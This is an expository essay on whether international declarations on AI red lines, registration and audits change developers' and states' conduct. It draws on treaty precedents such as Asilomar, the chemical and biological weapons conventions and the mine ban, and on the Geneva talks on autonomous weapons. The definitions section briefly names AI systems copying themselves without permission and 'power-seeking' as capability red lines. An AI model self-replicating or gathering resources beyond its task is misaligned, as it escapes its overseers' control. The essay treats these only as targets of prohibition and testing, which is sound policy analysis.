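# International declarations on AI red lines and audits: do they shape practice?

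## What red lines, audits and declarations are, and how to tell whether they work

International declarations on AI red lines are public statements in which scientists, companies or governments name things that artificial intelligence must never do or be used for. Common examples are killing without human control and an AI system copying itself without permission. Many declarations also ask developers to register their most powerful models with an authority and to let outsiders audit them. The declarations have no legal force of their own. It is hard to tell whether they change what developers and states do, because people readily promise what they were going to do anyway.

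On 22 September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026.

### The terms

A *red line* is a specific prohibition on an AI use or behaviour that its supporters regard as unacceptable in all circumstances. A law that allows mass surveillance only with a judge's permission restricts the practice, but it is not a red line because it permits exceptions.

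A *use red line* limits what people or states do with AI, and the usual example is a ban on mass surveillance. A *capability red line* limits what an AI system can do or does by itself, such as replicating without human authorisation. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, uses surveillance to show that both kinds can apply to the same subject. A use red line could forbid anyone to deploy AI to watch public spaces. A capability red line could require designers to build AI agents that will not track a user's neighbours even when the user tells them to.

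Whether a red line prohibits a use or a capability determines how a violation can be detected. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) catalogued the rules of places that host no *frontier developer*, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. They point out that an authority can enforce a use prohibition by policing conduct, whereas a capability prohibition implies testing the system beforehand. Prohibitions on use outnumbered those on capability nearly four to one in their sample, so enforcement mostly happens after somebody has done harm. Red lines and audits often appear in the same document because, without outside testing, only the developer's word shows that a system complies with a capability red line.

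A document's title does not reliably show whether it is legally binding. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, states often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they do not intend binding obligations, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992. Yet the British-Chinese Joint Declaration on Hong Kong of 1984 is a treaty. In the debate over AI, a *declaration* is a public statement of commitment or demand that creates no legal duty by itself, though it may carry what the Department of Justice Canada calls "political or moral force". A *binding instrument* is a treaty, protocol or law that creates legal duties for those it covers, such as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. The convention binds states that ratify it, and it needs five ratifications, three of them from member states, to enter into force, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026)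 records.

A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for, which levels of risk it treats as intolerable and what it does when they are reached. OpenAI's, for example, provides for halting development of a model with "critical" hacking ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. That level is a *threshold*, the point at which a duty or restriction begins. Some thresholds are numbers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, passes 10²⁵. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Many company thresholds are less precise. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) singles out "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon as a phrase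 that identifies the right concern but doesn't give an enforcer anything to measure.

*Registration* is a duty to notify an authority of a model or training run, usually above some threshold. For example, a rule might require developers to inform a ministry before starting any run of more than 10²⁶ operations.

In an *audit*, a party other than the developer examines whether a model or company meets a stated standard. For example, an outside firm might read a developer's internal records to see whether staff followed the safety framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two activities within an audit, evaluation, which measures what a system or company is like, and verification, which confirms a particular claim, such as a training-compute figure. Between states, *verification* has a narrower meaning, which is how one party to an agreement checks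 that another is keeping it. For example, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes a hypothetical rule that developers regularly test large models for risks to international security. If two governments agreed to that rule, verification would be whatever lets each confirm that the other's developers ran the tests.

### How a statement without legal force could change conduct

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, describe "hard" law as precise and binding, with a third party given authority under it. They observe that states, firms and activists often prefer arrangements that relax some of these features, so weak legal force is often a choice. A declaration that creates no legal duty may still matter, but any influence it has must come through some other route, and there are at least five possibilities.

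The simplest way a declaration can shape practice is by helping developers coordinate. A developer that is willing to admit outside testers but unsure how much access is normal can adopt the standard its competitors have signed. Brundage and colleagues expect early norms on access and disclosure to shape what formal oversight can later require.

A signature also exposes the signer to criticism. The political scientist Beth Simmons argued that governments raise expectations when they accept a treaty obligation, and damage their reputations if they fail to meet those expectations. AI companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House from 2023 onwards were exposed in a similar way. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored sixteen signatories, from OpenAI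 at 83% down to Apple at 13%. They could not have done this without a pledge to score the companies against. But the White House had not set up any monitoring, and the researchers had to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

Legislators can copy wording from a declaration into law, and buyers can copy it into contracts. The AI Act, for example, uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, which comes from non-binding principles. A declaration can also become binding over time without a new text, as provisions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did when they became customary law.

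Declarations could also affect practice through company insiders, though this route is the hardest to observe. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on company safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. A team member who already wanted more testing can cite the company's public promise when resisting that pressure. Such arguments seldom become public, so the lack of evidence for this route is only weak evidence against it.

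Finally, a declaration may create an institution, which can keep working after the signatories have turned to other things if it has staff and a budget. The AI summits that began in 2023 led to a network of government safety institutes, and UN member states agreed in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

A sixth possibility is that the declaration changes nothing but appears to. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. If that impression reduces the demand for a law, the declaration has made matters worse.

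### Timing, specificity and cost

Three tests help to separate influence from coincidence.

*Timing* means checking whether the practice began after the statement. If a company already employed outside testers in 2022, a 2023 pledge was not the reason it hired them. The test is easy to apply because releases and policies are dated, but it is better at ruling out influence than at establishing it. A practice that starts a year after a pledge may result more from a new customer, a frightening incident or a bill that is widely expected to pass.

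*Specificity* is how closely the practice follows the statement's wording. If a declaration asked companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and four companies then adopted exactly 72 hours, they might have chosen that number independently, but it would be an unlikely coincidence. The OECD definition in the AI Act is this kind of evidence.

Much of the actual wording is too vague for anyone to trace its effect on practice. Two of the scorers in the White House study, working separately, agreed on 363 of 480 judgements, and the team attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous text. It is unclear, for example, what would fulfil a commitment to "protecting children". Capability red lines vary considerably in how precise they are. Self-replication involves identifiable actions, so a tester can look for it. "Power-seeking" is much harder to identify, because an AI system that gathers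 extra computing power may only be finishing the task its user gave it. Precision also has a drawback, because a developer could comply with a precise red line without reducing the risk that prompted it. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from that risk.

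The test of *cost* is whether the actor gave up something it wanted, such as a sale, a launch date or a weapon. The idea comes from a dispute over treaties. Scholars had noticed that states mostly comply with the agreements they sign, even with little enforcement, and some took this as good news. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied with a story about school orchestras. A school board member who favours budget cuts attends concerts in two districts and hears no more wrong notes in the district that has cut rehearsals by three quarters. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without considering that the under-rehearsed orchestra may have switched to easier music.

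States tend to join treaties they already expect to comply with. On this view, the thing to measure is an agreement's *depth*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In the White House scores, all sixteen companies met the indicator for reporting what their models can do. Such reports also advertise the models, so companies may have had reason to publish them anyway, and the passes are not good evidence that the commitments influenced them. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, from theft. This doesn't prove neglect, because some of them may have good security that they prefer not to describe.

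### The selection problem

All three tests are meant to address the same problem. Actors choose whether to sign, and those who sign may be the ones who would have acted anyway. An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Forty companies are invited to pledge that they will let outsiders test every new model before release, and twenty sign.

| | Companies | Outside testing in the year before the pledge | Outside testing two years after |
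|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 20 | 14 | 18 |
| Did not sign | 20 | 4 | 6 |

Two years after the pledge, 90% of signatories comply, and 30% of the other companies do the same testing. The pledge doesn't explain all of that 60-point gap, because 14 of the 18 compliant signatories were testing before it existed. Testing rose by 20 percentage points among signatories and by 10 among the rest. If signatories would also have risen by 10 points without the pledge, it accounts for the other 10, or two companies out of twenty.

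Even that figure is uncertain, and it could be too high or too low. The two companies may have signed because they had already hired their testers. But only six signatories were not yet testing when they signed, and four of them started, compared with two of the sixteen non-signatories who were not yet testing. By that comparison, the pledge looks rather effective. It may also have led some non-signatories to start testing, if customers began to expect outside testing from every company. In that case, subtracting the non-signatories' trend removes part of the pledge's effect.

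Real data can look much like this. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which states promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. In her data for 1967 to 1997, signatories had restrictions in about 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%. Simmons had analysed the same records and found that signing had a substantial effect, even after allowing for measurable differences between the two groups. But von Stein found that among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions dropped from 70% to 31% around four years *before* signature. After she also adjusted for unmeasured reasons for signing, the commitment itself appeared to do little to constrain states.

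The published reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), conceded that selection was a real problem but disputed the conclusion. It argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A treaty may attract states that are already inclined to comply, then hold them to it when the inclination fades. That point seems right, whether or not the reply was also right to criticise von Stein's statistical method for its strong assumptions. The Fund's habit of urging members to remove their restrictions before signing also helps explain the early drop. Some of what the timing test discards as prior behaviour may therefore be preparation for signing. For any AI pledge, it helps to know how long the negotiations lasted and what the companies changed during them.

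The White House commitments show signs of the same sorting. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% on the scorecard, and the eight that signed in September averaged about 45%. The two-month head start is unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups then had more than fifteen months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the text better. They recommend that signatories publish what they did for each commitment, so that outsiders can tell whether the commitment changed what the companies did.

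### Words, conduct and pressure

"Compliance" can mean three things. A company can put a declaration's wording into a policy. It can change its conduct, for example by holding back a model until the testers have finished. And it can keep to that conduct under pressure, such as when a rival is about to launch or a large customer wants the restriction removed. Evidence becomes scarcer at each step, because companies publish their policies but not most of their release decisions. The White House scorecard mainly measures wording and visible activity. Meta, for instance, received credit for protecting children because it had partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scorers knew this, but they consistently gave credit for any constructive step.

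Good behaviour in calm conditions is a weak guide to behaviour under pressure. A model by Downs and colleagues explains why. Two states start with tariffs of 100% on each other's goods and agree to cut them. As the agreed cut deepens, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. A 5% cut holds if each side would answer cheating with two periods of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37%. Those figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern also applies to AI pledges. A developer that has published model descriptions for three years has kept a promise it had little reason to break. That record doesn't show whether it would keep a pledge that required it to shelve a finished model while a competitor sold one just like it.

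## What earlier declarations on dangerous technologies achieved, 1975 to 2005

Promises about weapons and laboratory science have a much longer record than promises about AI, and some have since come under pressure. Advocates of AI red lines often appeal to that record. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Mine Ban Treaty and the UN Declaration on Human Cloning as evidence that states can agree on prohibitions. When the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) hosted the launch of a proposed compact on extreme AI risks, GCSP's *The essential convergence* (2026) listed the landmine ban and arms control agreements among successes that might offer lessons.

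Most of these precedents are treaties, which have a legal force that AI declarations lack. If a treaty failed to change conduct, a declaration on the same subject would presumably have done no better. If a treaty succeeded, the legal duty or the inspectors may have been the cause, so its success is weaker evidence about declarations.

### Asilomar and the funders' rules

Scientists made one of the early promises themselves. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from a monkey virus to genes from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that tumour genes from the virus might get into *E. coli* and put laboratory workers at risk. Berg postponed further work because he couldn't be certain his staff were safe. Other laboratories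 continued, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had given *E. coli* a gene for antibiotic resistance.

In July 1974 Berg and ten co-signers, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to suspend certain experiments until a conference could assess the hazards. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) recalled that everyone observed the pause, although many scientists objected to it. The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, with about 150 scientists, some lawyers and 16 journalists. Most participants favoured resuming the work under strict rules, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in July 1976. These set a level of physical containment for each type of experiment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers on exit. Riskier experiments also required bacteria weakened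 so that only about one in 100 million was likely to survive outside the laboratory.

Asilomar does well on timing and specificity. Laboratories were moving fast before the letter and stopped after it, and a scientist could check a laboratory against the guidelines item by item. It is harder to judge how much scientists sacrificed. Cohen and Boyer put their own lead at risk, but only seven months passed between the letter and the conference, and nobody had to give up a product. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, so it is unknown whether biologists would have kept to a ten-year pause.

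The threat of losing funding also helped hold scientists to the rules, because the NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support. It had no such leverage over companies that spent their own money.

Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work for later controversies such as stem cells and genetically modified crops. At Asilomar the scientists had raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before a lasting opposition formed, whereas the newer disputes involved economic self-interest and clashing moral values. His contrast may be slightly overstated, since *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes commercial aspirations that were already in tension with safety concerns during the experiments that led to the pause. Still, no company in 1975 had sales of a recombinant drug to protect.

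### Two weapons conventions, one with inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for hostile purposes, but it has no body to verify compliance. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

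The Biological Weapons Convention does not explain why the United States gave up biological weapons, because President Nixon had already renounced them in 1969. The Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme after signing, partly behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, even though it was one of the treaty's three official depositaries. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and it was 1992 before President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility. Negotiators later spent years on an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

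Rivals agreed on the text of the convention at the height of the Cold War, and the *Global Call* presents it as proof that cooperation is possible despite mutual distrust. But one of them then violated the agreement on an industrial scale, and the others had no right to carry out inspections.

Inspection would have been difficult anyway, because the prohibition depends on purpose, and a vaccine maker and a weapons laboratory can grow the same bacteria in the same tanks. But the broad wording hasn't dated. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that lawyers generally read international law as technology-neutral, so the convention can cover synthetic biology without mentioning it.

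The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their chemical weapons and the plants that made them, and gives inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons the right to enter, check the declarations and watch the destruction. On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last munition that any member had declared. OPCW (2023) put the verified total at 72,304 tonnes, and India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention counted eight states as its source. Jakob, in *Chemical weapon control and disarmament*, counted 193 members at the end of that year. Only Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan were not members.

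Of these precedents, the Chemical Weapons Convention provides the best evidence that states bore a cost, because they destroyed weapons they had paid for and then paid for the destruction too. But much of this destruction might have happened without the convention. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on large cuts in 1990. The convention's own contribution is clearer in verification, which let each government see that the others were really disarming.

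One limit of the inspections is that they rely on what states declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up the stocks it declared, yet international investigators concluded that its forces used sarin in 2017. Because chemistry also has many peaceful uses, inspectors visit commercial plants as well as arsenals. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reports that they increased these industrial visits in 2023. This access to private industry is one reason people designing AI audits study the convention.

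### Landmines and cloning

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, a model for campaigners seeking a treaty on autonomous weapons, bans the use, production, storage and transfer of mines set off by their victims. Anti-mine campaigners and middle-sized states pushed it through without the largest military powers. By December 2025, 166 countries had joined, but Russia and the United States had not (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

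Supporters argue that the treaty restrained even those outsiders by making mines disreputable. The American record partly supports this, since US forces have hardly used anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991. But Congress halted American exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, which suggests that the wider campaign against mines, or a change in the army's needs, explains at least part of that restraint. The restraint has also been weakest where it was most needed. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, as the Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* records. In 2024 the United States agreed to send its own mines to Ukrainian forces.

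In 2025 five members of the Mine Ban Treaty gave notice that they were leaving. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December, and MAG, a mine-clearance charity, gave 10 January 2026 as the date for Finland and 20 February for Poland. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five countries border Russia and cited its invasion of Ukraine. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that Lithuania planned to begin producing mines with Finland in early 2026. The treaty's exit rule may have encouraged the five to act early, because a state must give six months' notice and can't withdraw during an armed conflict.

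Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reported at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020. The withdrawals don't explain this total, because the first took effect only four days before the year ended. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) points to Myanmar's civil war and to Syria. Clearance also continued, and MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that 163 square kilometres of land were cleared and 115,000 mines destroyed in 2025.

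The departures are also evidence that the treaty once constrained its members. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines. The treaty changed Finland's conduct until the government judged the danger from Russia to be too great, and Finland now wants mines again.

The cloning declaration went wrong much earlier, during negotiations. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning babies, a practice almost every government opposed. Costa Rica led a group that wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research too, and Belgium led a group that opposed the wider ban. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding text by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The *Global Call* nevertheless lists it among its examples of "binding rules".

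The 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning asks states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Each government can decide which forms those are. Britain, which had outlawed reproductive cloning in 2001 and licensed research on cloned embryos in 2004, voted against the declaration and kept both policies. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned baby, but little of that is due to the declaration, because the procedure is dangerous and many countries had already banned it. Negotiators had come close to unanimous agreement on a ban on reproductive cloning, but lost it in the dispute over whether to ban all human cloning.

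### Do treaties change behaviour on average?

Precedents chosen by advocates are a poor guide to what treaties usually do. The broadest attempt to find out is a synthesis that Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, which Poirier and Hoffman summarise in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The team looked for every quantitative evaluation of a treaty among more than two countries. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that they searched through 24,096 records from eleven databases and found 224 usable studies. Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail for statistical pooling, and that the team ended up analysing 53 treaties.

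The researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, so that they could compare outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour. A Z-statistic reflects precision as well as size, so a small effect in a huge data set can score as highly as a large effect in a small one.

Trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Two of the largest benefits for social and civil liberties, less child labour and easier migration, were associated with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, while the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit,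 knowing they face few consequences.

A finding of "no measurable effect" doesn't show that a treaty had no effect, and Poirier and Hoffman concede that some treaties have lacked rigorous study. Statistical comparison also requires countries outside the treaty and conduct that researchers can observe, but a convention with 193 members leaves few outsiders, and secret weapons laboratories don't appear in the data. The averages therefore give reason to doubt new security treaties, but they don't disprove what inspectors saw in Kentucky.

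Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. Enforcement here means that a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific consequence. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency showed no such association, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that audits alone will keep AI developers honest. But states may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already expect to obey, in which case selection explains part of the apparent benefit of enforcement.

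Evidence on voluntary texts is thinner. A World Health Organization code of practice discourages rich countries from recruiting health workers from countries that are short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* followed four high-income countries and found that, four years after adoption, most of the officials and experts interviewed saw no significant change in policy as a direct result of the code. Results were almost the same in interviews eleven months after adoption, so a slow start probably doesn't explain the lack of change.

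The synthesis also found larger effects at signing than at ratification or entry into force. Hoffman and Poirier take this as a sign that negotiations themselves change governments, through contact, publicity and pressure from peers. If so, declarations could have this effect too, since they are signed even though they have no legal force afterwards. Von Stein's data on the International Monetary Fund's Article VIII suggest another explanation. States were least likely to restrict payments in the year they signed, because the Fund generally wouldn't let them sign with restrictions in place. Restrictions rose somewhat about two years later. A researcher who measured compliance at signature would therefore have found it at its highest, whatever effect the treaty itself had.

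Estimates of how much of the Article VIII effect is due to selection depend on the method used. Simmons had estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, and von Stein reduced the figure to 13. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that most of the gap came from other modelling choices, especially how each side accounted for the time since a country's last restriction. When they held those choices fixed and corrected only for selection, the estimate for countries one year past their last restriction fell from 16.4 points to 12.9. They then matched signatories with non-signatories that had similar measured traits and found an effect close to the original. In a typical matched sample, the drop in restrictions before signature shrank to less than five points.

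Matching can't adjust for factors nobody has measured, such as how sincerely a government believes in open markets. Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, illustrate the problem with research on telephone calls to American voters. Two political scientists used matching to compare people whom the campaign had meant to call but hadn't with people it had never meant to call. Neither group had been called, but matching still showed a 5.6-point difference in turnout, which could have been mistaken for an effect of calling. Braumoeller and colleagues then reanalysed the IMF data with a model that estimates the decision to sign and later conduct together. They found that the treaty both screened and constrained its signatories. The constraint was smaller than Simmons had first reported, but it lasted longer.

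That seems the most defensible reading of Article VIII, but the finding concerns a monetary rule backed by a powerful organisation, the Fund. No AI declaration has comparable backing.

### What the successes had, and what AI lacks

Asilomar and the Chemical Weapons Convention changed conduct more clearly than the other precedents, and in both cases someone could act against violators without their consent. The NIH could stop a grant, and members of the convention could send inspectors and punish violators, as they did in 2021 by suspending Syria's voting rights.

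Both also called for sacrifices that participants could accept. Biologists wanted their research to continue safely, and the major armies had come to see nerve gas as of limited use. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* describes a problem as "benign" when states want the same thing and increasingly "malign" as their preferences diverge. Some analysts use this idea to explain why the European Community met its ozone targets so quickly. The mine ban became less benign for Finland when the threat from Russia grew. Because the two successes combined enforcement with low stakes, we can't tell from this history how well enforcement would work on something that states badly want.

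Frontier AI is probably malign in this sense, since governments and companies expect large military and commercial gains from it. It also differs physically from anything the chemical convention covers. Inspectors can weigh a tonne of nerve agent and watch it burn, but deleting one copy of a model's weights doesn't show whether others remain, because copies are easy to make and fit on a few hard drives. Rules for AI therefore need to rely partly on things that are harder to hide, such as large computing centres.

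Private companies lead AI development and fund most of their work from investment and sales, so no public funder has the leverage over them that the NIH had over biologists in 1976. Inspectors can enter commercial plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but only because governments agreed to this by treaty and then required their own industries to admit them.

A more familiar difficulty is that AI has both harmful and legitimate uses. A simple ban can cover anti-personnel mines because they have one function, but a model that finds software flaws helps people repair them as well as exploit them. A prohibition based on purpose would run into the same trouble as the one on biological weapons. The chemical convention combines its general ban with lists of specific substances and the quantities a plant must declare. A comparable list for AI would have to name capabilities, which testers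 can't measure nearly as exactly as chemists weigh a precursor.

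## Military AI: autonomous weapons and nuclear command, 2012 to 2026

The oldest AI red line concerns weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. Campaigners have demanded a treaty against them since 2013, and governments have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Armies have been developing such weapons throughout, so what states said in Geneva can be compared with what they bought and used.

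### The American rule came first

On 21 November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive doesn't ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also give most autonomous weapons an extra review before development and another before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review. The Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can track and shoot down a missile by itself because the crew may have only seconds to react.

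Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban, two days before the directive. Officials can't have written the directive in two days, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition for a treaty, did not launch until April 2013. On timing alone, no international declaration explains the American rule. The Defense Department reissued the directive in January 2023 with the same standard of human judgement and the same two reviews, and added a requirement to follow the department's ethical principles for AI. The department can waive the reviews for urgent military need. It doesn't publish their results, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviews have ever stopped a weapon.

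### What researchers promised

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, released an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it. They called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" and warned of an arms race. They argued that nuclear weapons need rare materials, but armed drones with targeting software would use ordinary parts, so they would become cheap enough for terrorists and warlords once a major army had developed them. The letter exempted cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones if people made all the targeting decisions. It did not define "offensive", although an army can use the same drone to attack a town or defend one.

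Signatories of the institute's July 2018 pledge made a stronger commitment, promising to take no part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. About 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals signed. Most were academics or companies with no weapons business, so they gave up little by signing.

Google DeepMind, which also signed, is a somewhat better test. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind and personally signed the 2018 pledge, co-wrote the announcement. The change didn't break the pledge, which covers only lethal autonomous weapons, but it removed a broader restriction just as military customers were becoming more interested in AI.

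### Talks in Geneva, 2014 to 2026

Governments chose to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention is a framework to which states add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. Supporters of a new protocol often cite the 1995 protocol that banned blinding lasers before any army had used them. That protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news site's account of the latest talks. But the convention's parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal, and they last adopted a protocol in 2003.

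Informal meetings began in 2014, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts first met in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. The principles affirm that international humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid excessive harm, applies fully to autonomous weapons. People remain responsible for a weapon's use under the principles, because accountability can't be transferred to a machine. Another principle warns against describing the weapons as if they were human. None of the eleven prohibits a weapon, so every government could endorse them without changing its plans.

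A review conference in 2021 failed to open treaty negotiations. In 2023 the parties gave the experts a more modest task: to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). This let the experts draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. Their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" between sessions. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was good enough to start negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 states supported that view.

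The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. They had to cut a lot from the draft to reach consensus. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), citing the *Washington Post*, reports that American and Russian representatives removed some safeguards from the draft.

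The surviving elements still describe some practical limits, which 日本時事新聞 lists as a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on the kinds of target and on the scale, duration and area of an operation, and a way to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. States should also guard against bias in data and models. Much of this resembles good practice in a careful army, and qualifications such as "where feasible" leave much to the commander's judgment.

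### Which weapons to ban and which to restrict

Most treaty proposals have two tiers. States would ban some autonomous weapons outright and allow the rest under restrictions.

The version of the ban that France and Germany promoted from 2022 would cover weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Commanders have little use for weapons they can't command, so armies would give up almost nothing under this ban.

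The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict, proposed a stricter version in 2021. The ICRC counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Typically, a sensor detects something that matches a general "target profile", such as the shape and heat of a tank. The user knows what kind of object the weapon will hit, but may not know which one, when or where.

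The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, area, duration and scale, and a person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off. Under these rules, an army could lawfully send a drone to search an empty stretch of road for tanks for twenty minutes, but not to search for men with rifles, however accurate its software was.

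This ban on targeting people is the part of the ICRC's proposal that would constrain armies most. Its supporters think it is immoral to leave a decision about a human life to a sensor and a profile. They also point out that the law protects soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded, and that software may not recognise them. The United States argued in a paper of 4 November 2026 that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Either side could be right about a particular weapon. Armies seldom publish the error rates that would settle the matter, and rates measured in open desert would be a poor guide to how a weapon performs in a city.

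In 2023 the United States, Britain, Japan and several allies circulated draft articles that would prohibit weapons incapable of complying with international humanitarian law. Existing law already forbids such weapons, so the articles would mainly have clarified duties that states accept. The experts' 2026 report was closer to this position than to the ICRC's. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC complained that the experts had only reaffirmed general principles of humanitarian law, and that the final text left out a ban on unpredictable weapons that had wide support.

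### Why "meaningful human control" is hard to define

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out cases where a person presses a fire button whenever a computer recommends it, without understanding the situation. Most governments agree that such a person isn't really in control, but they agree on much less beyond that.

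One difficulty is that people can exercise control at different moments. Suppose an officer sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a two-kilometre square during the next half-hour. She hasn't chosen the specific tank, and she can't call the drone back if an enemy jams the radio link. One government may think that setting the area, type of target and time limit is enough control, while another may want her to approve the strike itself.

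Requiring approval for each strike could leave an army with less human judgement, even as the number of human approvals rises. An operator who must approve sixty suggestions an hour has a minute for each and may begin to trust the computer without checking, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

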